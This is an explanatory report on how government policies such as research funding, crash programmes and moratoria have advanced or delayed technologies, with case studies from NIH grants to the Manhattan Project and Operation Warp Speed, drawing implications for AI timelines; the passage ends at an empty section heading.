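# How Much Government Policy Has Changed the Pace of Frontier Technologies, and What This Implies for AI Timelines

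## How a change in the pace of a technology is measured

Governments fund new technologies, buy them early, license them, restrict them and sometimes ban them. This report is about how many years such policies have advanced or delayed technologies, and how much that should affect AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The historical cases follow no single pattern. American utilities had almost stopped ordering new nuclear power stations by the end of the 1970s, and orders did not resume for decades. Biologists resumed gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms, soon after their moratorium on it. To estimate the number of years gained or lost in either case, a historian needs a measure of the technology's progress and an estimate of what that measure would have been without the policy.

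### What a policy can change

The pace of a technology is the yearly improvement in some stated measure of it, and the choice of measure can determine whether the pace appears to have changed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide to finding sudden jumps in historical data, uses the cotton gin as an example. A better gin might increase the cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, the cotton a worker gins in a day, or the number of gins in use, and it might lower the cost of ginned cotton, but these measures need not change together.

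Most measures of a technology's pace track its frontier, cost or deployment. The frontier is the best performance anyone has achieved by a given date. Deployment is the spread of the technology into use. If a country bans the sale of a new kind of battery, deployment there stops at once, but the record for energy stored per kilogram may keep rising because laboratories can still build and test cells. If the government instead buys a million batteries of an existing design, deployment jumps and the price probably falls, while the frontier stays where it was.

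A policy can also change which country reaches a technology first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries racing to build advanced AI and separates three quantities that people often confuse. The capability gap is how far the follower's capabilities are behind the leader's. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader halted. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower lags by six months but would need twelve to catch a halted leader, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it gains less from them as the gap closes. A leader that halted for eleven months would therefore still be ahead, but the world's frontier would not have advanced during that time. A rule that slowed only the follower would widen the lag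 without delaying the frontier.

### The levers

Governments have mostly used six levers:

- Research money: grants, tax credits and state laboratories pay for work that firms would not fund alone.
- Guaranteed purchases: the state promises to buy a product before it can compete on price, which gives producers volume and a reason to invest.
- Licensing and approval rules: a firm must satisfy a regulator before it builds or sells.
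- Moratoria and bans: a moratorium halts a stated kind of work for a time, by agreement or by law, while a ban has no planned end.
- Export controls: the state forbids or licenses the sale of goods, software or services to foreign buyers.
- Compulsory sharing of patents: a court or ministry makes a patent holder license its inventions to others, rivals included.

Economists know far more about the effects of some policies than others. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, judged tax credits and direct public funding the most productive policies in the short run, and a larger supply of trained people likely to be more effective in the longer run. Van Reenen (2022) presented a table grading the quality and conclusiveness of the evidence. Research tax credits and skilled immigration score high on both, direct grants score medium, and "grand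 innovation challenges" score low on both. All nine rows concern ways of promoting innovation. The table omits moratoria, approval rules and export controls, so estimates of how much governments can slow a technology have to rely more on case histories.

Proposals for AI often target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Some would temporarily stop the most capable systems from improving. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast those systems improve without stopping their improvement.

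### Counting the delay in years

The counterfactual delay of a policy is how many years later a technology reached a milestone than it would have without the policy. The number is negative if the policy sped things up. The comparison should include other groups' efforts, because when several groups are close to the same result, stopping one of them may barely change the date. Ord makes a related point about farming in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so anyone who had made it happen sooner would only have brought forward something that was coming anyway.

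Ord distinguishes a delay, which shifts the rest of a path of progress later by a fixed amount, from a slow-down, which stretches it. He writes about the value of humanity's whole future, but the distinction also applies to technologies. After a two-year delay, every later milestone comes two years late. Under a permanent slow-down, the gap grows with each milestone, so a statement such as "the policy set the technology back two years" means little unless it specifies the milestone.

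Two conversions cover most of the historical cases. For a period of T years during which a technology moves at a fraction r of its normal speed,

delay = (1 − r)T.

If a technology moves at r times its ordinary pace for T years, it makes rT years' worth of ordinary progress, and the delay is T − rT years. Three years at half speed cause a delay of 1.5 years, and a complete halt (r = 0) causes a delay as long as the halt itself. A crash programme that doubles the pace for three years (r = 2) gives a delay of minus three years.

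The other conversion deals with a single blow, such as the loss of a factory or a tax that multiplies the price. If the blow sets the measure back by a factor k, on a trend that improves by a factor g each year, the technology needs n years to recover the lost ground, where gⁿ = k. Hence

delay = log k / log g.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. On a trend with that rate, g is the square root of two, about 1.41, and a fourfold setback takes four years to make up. The same setback takes longer to make up on a slower trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate that the price of solar modules has fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. At that rate, a fourfold rise in price would take about thirteen years to undo.

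Figures of this kind depend heavily on the estimate of the earlier trend. AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 units, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump put the technology 95 years ahead of the trend. If researchers had estimated the earlier rate at one unit a year, the same jump would have put it 195 years ahead.

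Both formulas also assume that the old trend resumes after a setback and that lost progress is never made up. For ordinary setbacks, a study by Farmer and Lafond gives this some support. They compared two ways of forecasting a technology's cost. One fits a fixed trend line to past costs and assumes that costs soon return to it after a bad year. The other, a random walk with drift, starts from last year's cost and applies the average rate of improvement plus a random shock, so the effect of a bad year is permanent. When they used earlier data to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies, the random walk did better on average, especially over short horizons. This supports treating a setback as lasting. However, many of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few for a direct statistical test of the difference, and the study covered ordinary fluctuations in cost. A deliberate halt, during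 which the rest of the world carries on, could have a different effect.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through such a halt. An AI developer pauses for twelve months at the start of what would have been an 18-month climb to a final milestone. Meanwhile its stock of chips keeps growing, at a rate that doubles research capacity every year, and when work resumes all of that capacity goes into use. If t₀ is the month in which a milestone would have arrived and t the month in which it does arrive, Gan's equation for this case reduces to

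2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 1.

The next milestone (t₀ close to zero) comes the full twelve months late. For the final milestone, t₀ is 18 months and t is a little over 23, a delay of about five months. Unused potential that builds up in this way and allows faster progress later is called overhang. Gan still scores the pause as a twelve-month delay, using the most delayed milestone rather than the last, arguing that a rival could have overtaken in between.

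A permanent slowdown delays later milestones more than earlier ones. If the pace halves for good, a milestone two years away becomes four years away, and one ten years away becomes twenty. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found this pattern in a model where halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. They used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time, which arrives later with or without the slowdown, is delayed by seven years. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research by doing some of the work themselves, and if they do, the delays could be quite different. The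 policy sensitivity of a forecast is the number of years its date moves when the forecaster adds or removes a stated policy.

### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy. The best substitute is usually a natural experiment, a real event that exposed some people, fields or places to a policy and spared others. Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* (2021) explains that such studies rely on differences that arise without any experimenter. For example, a flood might close one province's licensing office for two years, so that firms there cannot get permits while firms in the neighbouring province can. The state of the province's industry did not determine where the flood struck, so the neighbouring province is a fair guide to what would have happened if the office had stayed open.

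Comparing one place before and after an event gives much weaker evidence. Jaeger's *Nobel economics prize winners showed economists how to turn the real world* describes the economist David Card's study of Miami, where many people settled after more than 120,000 left the Cuban port of Mariel in 1980. The American economy was booming in 1979 and sinking in 1981, for reasons unconnected with the migrants, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly included the slump in the effect of their arrival. Card compared the change in Miami with the change in other cities, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If a new rule covers one branch of chemistry, and the number of new products there falls from 20 a year to 12 while an uncovered branch falls from 20 to 17, the rule's estimated effect is a loss of five products a year. The other three would have been lost anyway. This estimate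 depends on the assumption that the two branches would otherwise have moved in parallel.

Comparing a country that restricts a technology with one that doesn't can also mislead when there is leakage, meaning that restricted work moves to another country, firm or method that the rule does not reach. If a ban ends ten projects a year in one country and six of them start up across the border, the world loses four projects a year. A researcher who used the second country as the comparison would find a fall of ten in the first and a rise of six in the second, and would report an effect of sixteen.

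For cost records, the measure is the learning rate, which is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a device that costs $100 when the world has made a thousand of them costs $80 at two thousand and $64 at four thousand. The rate is negative if costs rise as production accumulates. A government may be able to lower a technology's cost by buying more of it, but a good fit between cost and cumulative production does not show that the purchases caused the fall. When production grows by a steady percentage each year, a curve based on production and a trend based on the calendar predict the same costs, and an earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite found the two roughly tied as forecasting tools.

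Whether a policy changes a technology's pace may depend on what other obstacles the technology faces. The binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would have sped the technology up. Suppose a drug needs two years for approval and its factory takes three years to build, with both starting on the same day. Shortening construction by a year would make the drug available a year earlier, but shortening approval by a year would make no difference because the factory would still take three years.

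### Standing dangers

Policy often responds to a technology's troubles instead of causing them. Regulators tighten rules after accidents, and ministers cancel programmes that have already run far over budget, so the restriction and the slow-down can share a cause. *Unnatural Experiments?* (Besley and Case, 2000) illustrates the general problem with workers' compensation in the American states. When lawmakers respond to local economic and political conditions, researchers may have to control for those conditions to get an unbiased estimate. The error can be large even for simple policies. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* used the timing of state elections to isolate changes in cigarette and beer taxes that did not merely respond to demand, and its estimates for both goods differed sizably from conventional ones.

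Much of the data comes from patents and papers, which don't directly measure when a technology reaches a milestone. If patenting falls by 10%, the milestone may not come 10% later, or late at all. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, concludes that inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions. Many patents are also worth little, and owners abandoned almost 60% of those granted in 1994 before the end of their term. Administrative changes can also reduce the number of patents granted. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the fall in American patents granted during the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office. Still, when Clancy looked back at 37 of his own research reviews that drew on both patent and non-patent studies, he judged that the two basically agreed about 85% of the time. This agreement is a reason to trust careful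 patent studies on the direction of an effect, but it gives much less support for converting their percentages into years.

Finally, famous cases are not a random sample. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, re-examined three well-known studies in comparative politics using cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, and the conclusions changed each time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) simulated comparative case studies and found that some rules for choosing cases support causal claims much more reliably than others. Histories of technology are open to the same problem. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from friends, question-and-answer sites and a public bounty, and its researchers warn that large jumps are likely to be heavily over-represented among the cases they studied. For restrictions, the bias could run either way.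 Historians seldom write books about a moratorium that lapsed after a year with little notice, which would make restrictions look more durable than they usually are. But they may also overlook a rule that stopped a technology at an early stage, which would make restrictions look less effective than they are.

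## Natural experiments on public research money

Governments tend to give research money to fields that already look promising. If a ministry doubles its cancer budget after a new kind of drug succeeds, more cancer drugs will probably follow, but companies would have pursued similar drugs anyway. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would therefore overstate the effect of the money. Natural experiments avoid this problem. They are easier to find for research money than for most other policies because agencies make thousands of separate awards under fixed rules, and because wars and rivalries change budgets suddenly.

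### Grants near the cut-off

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 180 standing committees of scientists, each covering a topic such as cell signalling, score and rank the applications. Separate institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, fund them. Each institute orders the applications in its area by their rank within their own committees, and pays for them in that order until its budget runs out.

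In the study's example, a cancer institute has applications from two committees, cell signalling and tumour physiology, each asking for $2 million. Ten applications, five from each committee, fall near the institute's cut-off, with five just above it and five just below. If chance alone decided which of the ten won, each topic could expect two and a half awards, worth $5 million. Cell signalling wins two and tumour physiology wins three, so tumour physiology has a windfall of $1 million and cell signalling has one of minus $1 million.

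The comparison is fair because the committees rated the two groups of five equally, with the same average score and the same average rank. One topic got more money only because of how the institute merged two separate rankings, in which an application's place depends partly on what else its committee happened to read that year. If cancer research on tumour physiology, the better-funded topic, later leads to more patents than cancer research on cell signalling, and better-funded topics also lead to more patents across thousands of such chance differences in funding, the money is the likely cause.

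Azoulay and colleagues applied this to 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, which they sorted into 14,085 research areas, each covering one disease and one scientific topic in one year. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. To connect grants with inventions, they found the papers that acknowledged each grant and then the patents, up to 2012, that cited those papers. They also counted patents that cited similar papers with no NIH support, because public money may replace company money. In that case, patents citing NIH research would increase, but the total number in the area would not.

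Azoulay and colleagues estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents in total, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to a little over five. A simpler method uses all the differences in funding that remain after adjusting for disease, topic and year. It gives a more precise estimate of 3.2, but less of the variation in funding it uses is due to chance. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was for.

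The design would fail if windfalls went to areas whose borderline applications were better in ways the scores missed. The team ran several checks for this. Excitement about an area usually lasts more than a year, so if it were causing the windfalls, an area's windfall in one year should help predict its funding in the next, but it did not. Among successful applications close to the cut-off, higher-priority ones led to no more papers or patents than lower-priority ones. Nobody could run the ideal check because most of the rejected projects never happened. The size of the effect also depends on how credit is divided for a patent that draws on many areas. The figure of 2.7 divides the credit equally among them, and giving every area full credit produces much larger numbers.

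The delays between funding and patents were long. Only 20% of the grants the NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985 had contributed to a patent within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was heading towards 40%. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of all grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug.

### Wartime and space-race contracts

The NIH study concerns small, unexpected differences in funding, and a large national effort might work differently. During the Second World War, the United States created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities. Its spending, about $7.4 billion in today's money, more than doubled the government's previous spending on science. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared American patenting with British and French patenting,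 before and after the war, in the technologies that the office supported most heavily. By 1970, American patenting in those technologies was more than 50% higher than British and French patenting, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

Britain and France are imperfect stand-ins for an America without the contracts, because both had military research of their own and came out of the war poorer and more damaged. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared American counties with one another. In the counties and technologies that received the most contracts, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level when the war ended, and later began a long climb. A researcher who stopped counting in 1950 might have concluded that the money had no lasting effect. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023),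 a note on a later draft, describes the effects as lasting through the 1970s. The climb was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same technologies before the war, so the contracts seem to have enlarged existing centres of invention more than they created new ones.

The space race offers a similar comparison within one country. NASA, the American space agency, gave most of its research work to private contractors and chose firms that already had useful skills. Those firms might have grown quickly without the contracts. To address this, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needs. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies. Because the list came from the Soviet programme,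 it did not depend on NASA's choice of suppliers. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992 and compared space-related industries with others, before and after the race began, in places with more and less early expertise.

Before the space race, the places with early expertise had grown at about the same rate as others. Afterwards, their space-related industries gained output, jobs and capital. Each dollar of contractor spending added about $1.60 to local manufacturing output, which is close to what economists usually find for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley detected no rise in the productivity of neighbouring firms, which would have been a sign of new knowledge spreading. They caution that their estimates leave out NASA's own laboratories, its university grants, industries other than manufacturing and any spread of technology abroad.

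Kantor and Whalley became more cautious about their results. They described the economic effects as "meaningful" in the 2023 draft but "only modest" in the published article (Kantor and Whalley, 2025). Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but that the economic results were narrower than people often assume. These findings don't directly show how much sooner rockets or guidance computers improved, because a programme can advance its own technology by years and still do little for nearby factories.

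### Effects on the whole economy

Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, warns that results from any one programme may not hold for government research support in general. To study that broader support, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, collected the research appropriations of five large federal agencies from 1947 to 2019. An appropriation is Congress's permission to spend. It often comes years before most of the spending, so its date is a better guide to when the policy changed than the date of the spending.

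Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 large changes in public research funding and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the reason for each. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package. The rest had other causes, such as the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik and President Nixon's "war on cancer". They then estimated how American productivity moved over the fifteen years after a change in funding. They measured total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

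An increase in civilian research appropriations that raised the government's stock of research capital by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. (Research capital is the total of past research spending, written down as it ages.) Productivity barely moved for several years, and the effect became clear only 8 to 15 years after the appropriation. Much of that delay occurred because spending changed little in the first year and a half and took about six years to peak. The number of researchers rose between the third and eighth years, and an index of valuable patents rose between the seventh and thirteenth.

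This comparison is between periods in one country's history, so it cannot be as clean as one between neighbouring grant applications. It would be misleading if Congress tended to spend more on research just when a new technology was about to raise productivity anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to rule this out by adjusting for earlier productivity trends and for the share prices of high-technology, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise early if investors see an important technology coming. The result held after many such adjustments. It also stayed about the same size when they left out NASA, though with much more uncertainty. Much of the precision comes from the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the evidence is considerably weaker without those years.

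Space spending alone also raised national productivity by about 0.2%. This can be consistent with the absence of local spillovers in the space-race study, because Kantor and Whalley compared places with one another, and that comparison would miss gains from knowledge that benefited all places equally. A national study can detect those gains, but it relies on far fewer independent events.

The evidence on military research is less clear. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from it within fifteen years, but their estimates were too uncertain to show whether the effect was positive or negative. Secrecy may slow the spread of military inventions, and the extra military money went mostly to developing products, while civilian increases put more into basic research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied more cases, relating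 private research spending to earlier government funding in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in individual French firms. Government funding may go to industries that already have good prospects, so they estimated its effect using predicted changes in defence research spending. They found that defence research increased both private research and productivity growth.

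The American data are partly consistent with this. For each extra dollar of defence research capital, private research capital rose by as much as 85 cents after about five years, then fell by a similar amount in the long run. Government spending on military research may well bring private research forward without permanently increasing it.

### When the money goes into pay

When research spending pushes up scientists' pay, some of the money goes to higher salaries rather than more research. A country cannot quickly produce more experienced physicists, so agencies and companies bid against each other for them. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage surveys to show that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence.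 Postrel notes in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. A general boom in engineering pay is therefore an unlikely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

If a programme's budget rose from $100 million to $150 million and higher wages absorbed 20% of the increase ($10 million), the other $40 million would buy research, so the programme would do 40% more research instead of 50% more. If salaries were its only cost, a pay rise of about 7% would be enough to do this, because existing staff would get the rise too. An estimate that ignored wages would overstate the increase in research by 25%. For the error to reach Goolsbee's 30 to 50%, higher wages would have to absorb about 23% to 33% of the new money.

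Even the 40% may overstate the gain to the world. If some of the new staff came from companies, those companies now do less research, and firms that received no public money have to pay more to keep their scientists. If all the new staff would otherwise have worked on the same technology elsewhere, the technology would be no further ahead.

How far this weakens the other studies depends on what they measured. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents, so their estimate already accounts for any money lost to higher pay within the research areas that won windfalls. But if NIH money raises biologists' pay in every area, a comparison between areas cannot detect that cost. Moretti and colleagues measured private research spending, which rises with scientists' pay even if firms do no additional research. Their finding on productivity is some reassurance, since higher pay alone would not make an industry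 more productive.

The shortage also eases with time. In the appropriations data, the number of new American doctorates in science and engineering was clearly higher seven or eight years after an increase in civilian research money, roughly the time needed to recruit and train a doctoral student. The wage problem is therefore worst in a crash increase that lasts three years, while a steady increase over fifteen years gives universities time to train more researchers.

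### From money to dates

Patents and productivity figures don't show when a technology reached a milestone, so converting these results to years requires an assumption about how the measured outcome relates to the milestone.

For the NIH grants, the simplest assumption is that a milestone arrives once an area has accumulated a certain number of patents. The estimates of Azoulay and colleagues imply that 10% more funding brings about 4.4% more patents. An area that received 10% more money throughout would therefore take about 9.6 years to reach a total that would otherwise take ten, and the milestone would come five months early. This calculation treats all patents as equally useful and assumes that a general funding increase would have the same effect as funding borderline grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one funded, so it is also unclear which milestone would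 come early.

The estimate from the wartime contracts is much larger but less reliable. A 50% lead in patenting equals about ten years of growth if patenting in those fields was otherwise growing by 4% a year, and about seven years if it was growing by 6%, though both rates are illustrative. The lead was also measured a quarter of a century after the war, by which time it reflected decades of private investment and local growth that the contracts had only helped to start. The estimate does not show that any particular wartime device came ten years early.

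Gains in national productivity are easier to convert into time because the normal rate of growth is known. From 2010 to 2021 productivity grew by 0.87% a year, so the 0.2% gain that Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute to a 1% larger stock of public research capital equals a little under three months of progress. From 1947 to 1969, when growth was 1.98% a year, the same gain equaled just over one month. If the effect scales up, a 10% larger stock would put productivity about 2.3 years ahead at the recent pace. The direct effect of the research is roughly half as large, because some of the gain came from schools, roads and other public works that expanded at the same time.

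Lower investment over a long period can have a larger effect. Public research contributed about 0.48 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1947 and 1969, but only 0.25 points between 1970 and 1989, after Congress had scaled back space and defence research. If the earlier contribution had continued, productivity at the end of the 1980s would have been about 4.6% higher, equal to nearly five years of growth at the rate of the time. This estimate assumes that the country could have kept expanding research at the earlier rate without running short of scientists. The figure is also an average across the whole economy, including many ordinary businesses that research reaches slowly. The frontier of a particular technology could have moved much more or much less, and it probably moved sooner than productivity did, since the number of new technology books rose within three to eight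 years.

An appropriation whose spending peaks in its sixth year can do little to speed up a milestone due in its third. A cut would likewise do little to delay that milestone, if cuts work like increases in reverse. Fieldhouse and Mertens assumed that they do and pooled cuts and increases in their estimates, so they did not test whether closing a laboratory does more harm than opening one does good. They cite work by Babina and colleagues, who found that cuts in federal grants to university researchers reduced publications and the founding of high-technology companies. If the timing in the appropriations study holds, a cut to American civilian research in 2025 would affect productivity mainly between 2033 and 2040.

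## Crash programmes with a fixed goal

Public research money usually takes many years to raise productivity, yet the United States tested an atomic bomb three and a half years after President Roosevelt first approved the attempt. Crash programmes like this have a stated goal and often a target date, so their speed can be measured. The usual explanation for the successful ones is that more funding speeds up the work when scientists already understand the basic science and engineers can do the rest in parallel.

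When the stages of a project run in parallel, the project takes only as long as its longest stage, rather than the sum of all the stages. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine that needs three months of trials and three months of factory building. A company that waits for the trial results before building can start large-scale production after six months. If it builds during the trials, it can start after three, but the factory is wasted if the vaccine fails. A government that wants the earlier date can pay for that risk.

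A programme can also fund several routes to the same goal. If each of six routes has a 30% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But if all six depend on the same undiscovered fact, they fail together, and the extra five add nothing. Missing scientific knowledge also prevents a programme from overlapping its stages, because nobody can build a factory for a product whose design depends on an experiment that hasn't been done.

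### The atomic bomb

When Roosevelt tentatively approved an atomic bomb programme in January 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for three years, but nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. It was also unclear which of two bomb fuels would be practical to make in quantity. The Manhattan Project therefore built plants for both, enriching uranium in Tennessee and making plutonium in Washington State. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars), about fifteen times an early estimate. At its peak, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP.

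The United States successfully tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later. Either fuel alone would have been enough to produce a bomb that summer, but nobody could have known this in 1942.

Other countries' efforts give some idea of what would have happened without the project. The German army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that sustained a chain reaction. Britain is a poor comparison for the war years because Roosevelt and Churchill partly merged their programmes (described in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project) and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. Britain continued alone after the war and tested a bomb in October 1952, almost six years after ministers decided to build one.

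The Soviet Union is the closest comparison. Its leaders knew about the Manhattan Project from spies but felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York account (1995) of the historian David Holloway's work. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the plan was to finish in two and a half years, but trouble with the plutonium reactor caused an eighteen-month delay. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin's order.

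The Soviet engineers had copied the Nagasaki design and knew it worked. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, reports that historians credit espionage with saving one to two years. American experts expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate of about 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the Manhattan Project, said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

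If the United States had waited until the war ended and then needed the same three and a half years, it would have tested its first bomb early in 1949. On that assumption, the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by about three and a half years. The true figure could easily be larger. Stalin rushed to build a bomb in response to the American one, and without the American bomb perhaps no government would have spent so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime.

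### Apollo

Apollo began with firmer science. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, said in its *Mission Possible?* that NASA already had all the physics it needed, so the Moon landing was mainly an engineering problem. Congress decided to fund the programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, a few months before President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, Apollo cost $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars), and at its peak it took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP.

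Without Apollo, the first Moon landing might have come decades later. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches, and nobody visited the Moon in the fifty years after the last American landing in 1972. Much of the delay without Apollo would have come from a lack of demand, because no company had a reason to pay for a Moon landing and governments lost interest once one side had won. The gain did not last for the same reason, and after 1972 no country could send people as far as Apollo had.

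The speed of these programmes depended on more than a large budget. From 1975 to 1980 the United States spent as much per year on energy technology as it had on Apollo, about $7 billion in 2008 dollars, and most observers think it got less for the money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the energy programmes had several goals, some of them in conflict, and that their products had to sell in a private market. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, and it could pay almost any price for them.

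### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In December 2020 American regulators authorised two covid-19 vaccines for emergency use, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, does not explain the whole difference, because development had begun before the government announced the programme on 15 May 2020. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, and the first volunteer had received it by 16 March, as *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* records. Pfizer says it took no public money for development, although its partner BioNTech had German government funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health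 & Human Rights*.

Warp Speed mostly added scale and overlap between stages of development. The government backed six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, roughly 0.2% of federal spending. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that every company that began the final phase of human trials did so before finishing the first. Some ran animal studies alongside human trials, and companies started large-scale manufacturing while still collecting trial data. The report also describes one company that took three weeks to review its second-phase results and move to the third phase, a step that might normally have taken six months.

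Advance purchases gave companies a reason to build more factories. The government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, as *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains. Ordinary prices would have been a weak incentive. Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that capacity to make one course of vaccine a year was worth about $6,200 to the world, while buyers paid between $4 and $60 a course.

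In their example, saving three months is worth $3 trillion if the pandemic costs $1 trillion a month. The three months are an assumption, so they are not evidence of what Warp Speed achieved. The example does show why scale mattered as well as an early start, because doubling capacity cuts the time needed to vaccinate 70% of the world from 21 months to ten and a half.

The programme met its date for the first doses but fell behind on volume. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses it aimed to produce. Trained staff were scarce, and some materials that used to arrive within a week took four to twelve weeks. According to Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, production eventually reached hundreds of millions of doses in early 2021, helped by contracts that gave vaccine makers priority over other buyers.

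Much of the speed of covid-19 vaccine development depended on older research. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced the inventions behind the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines, which use genetic instructions (mRNA) to make cells produce a harmless piece of the virus. Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005 they made mRNA that did not set off severe inflammation, and in 2013 they began the first human trial. Work on related viruses had also shown which form of the virus's spike protein a vaccine should copy. The American government spent at least $337 million on this research before the pandemic, about 1% of its eventual spending on mRNA covid-19 vaccines. If the virus had appeared in 2000, before researchers had solved the inflammation problem, government purchase orders could not have produced an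 mRNA vaccine within a year.

Warp Speed probably brought mass vaccination forward by months, and earlier research accounts for much of the rest of the time saved. Even within vaccine development, results depend heavily on the state of the science. No HIV vaccine had been licensed when the pandemic began, despite the $15 billion of research spending that Lalani and colleagues mention.

### The war on cancer

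When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, he called for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, according to Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon*. Two years earlier, campaigners had bought newspaper advertisements telling him "You Can Cure Cancer", and some wanted a cure by 1976. The Cancer Letter's *The False Allure of The Cancer Cure* reports that this date was already appearing less often in public appeals when the act passed. The act provided $1.59 billion over three years, according to the Lasker Foundation's *The Promise of the Cancer Moonshot*. That averaged about 0.04% of GDP per year.

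No cure for cancer had come by 1976, and within a decade critics were calling the National Cancer Act a failure (Fred Hutch, *Nixon's War on Cancer*, 2016). Cancer killed nearly 608,000 Americans in 2022 (The Hill, *America's war on cancer rages on*), though the population was also larger and older by then. The act expanded research and created a network of cancer centres, and during the 1970s biologists learned a great deal about how normal genes can turn into cancer genes. Some of the money therefore helped to produce basic science that a cure would have required from the start. How much sooner those discoveries came because of the act is unknown, since no similar country went without both the extra research and its results.

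### Two attempts at machine intelligence

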